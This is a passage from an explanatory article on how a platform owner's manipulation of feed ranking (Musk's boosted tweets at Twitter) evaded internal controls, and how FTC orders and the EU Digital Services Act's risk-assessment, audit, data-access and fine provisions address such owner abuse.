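None of the six controls would have helped. The engineers had permission to change the ranking, and any additional reviewers would have approved the change, because Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix his numbers. Twitter already had a cap on how much one account could appear, and its engineers exempted Musk from it. Logs would have recorded the change, but the managers reading them had ordered it.

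Employees successfully resisted Musk on another occasion. In late 2022 he ordered them to give a group of outside writers "full access to everything". The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, describes a letter in which Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that longtime security staff kept the writers from directly entering internal systems. The staff had a legal reason to refuse because an FTC order strictly limited access to Twitter's user data, but no such order covered the ranking of tweets.

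An owner is therefore more likely to meet resistance if the law already forbids what he wants. But a weak law may not be enough. Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011, and Zatko says that one-time fines barely changed the company's priorities because executives and investors treated them as exceptions. He thinks it took other threats more seriously, such as continuing fines based on revenue, losing access to a market, and personal liability for executives. He also objects to companies paying for their own audits, because that gives the auditor a reason to please them.

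The New York investigators proposed a new regulator for "systemically important" social media companies, modeled on the way the United States supervises its largest banks. The regulator would run stress tests to see how well a platform could withstand a cyberattack or election interference. Congress has not created such a regulator, but the EU has a law with some of the same features.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

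The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include X, TikTok, Facebook and Google Maps. The rules do not cover email or private messaging, so they exclude Gmail's spam filter and apply to WhatsApp only for its Channels feature.

Four articles bear on the owner problem:

- Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, public security and public health. The platform has to consider its ranking systems and the possibility that someone will deliberately manipulate the service.
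- Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against those risks. Testing and changing the ranking system is one of the examples it gives, and better internal supervision is another.
- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent organization, which the platform pays for.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how the ranking works. Approved researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks, and platforms must also give qualified researchers access to data that is already public.

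The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue and add daily penalties until the platform complies, which is close to the kind of punishment Zatko says works. The Act's audits follow his advice less closely, because the platform still chooses and pays its auditors, although the Act bars those with certain conflicts of interest.

The Act has stopped at least one feature quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and liking posts. It had not done the risk assessment that Article 34 requires before such a launch. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. That August, it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

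Cases about ranking have been much slower. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about the ranking system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to keep its records of any further changes that year. Unlike a company's own logs, records covered by such an order are protected from an owner who might prefer to delete them. But by January 2026 the Commission had not announced a decision on this part of the investigation, and was widening it to cover X's new Grok-based ranking.

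In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had also reached the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

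The strict duties did not yet apply to Twitter when Musk boosted his tweets. If an owner did the same today, Article 34 might require a risk assessment first, but nobody outside the company would have to approve the change before it went live. An investigation could easily take longer than an election campaign. Researchers might notice the change sooner. The Queensland team checked Musk's reach with data from Twitter's interface for outside software, and that same month Twitter announced that it would end free access to it. X has since published its ranking weights, but outsiders can't confirm from this that the live system uses them. Researchers need data on which posts people actually see, and Article 40 gives them a legal right to ask for it.
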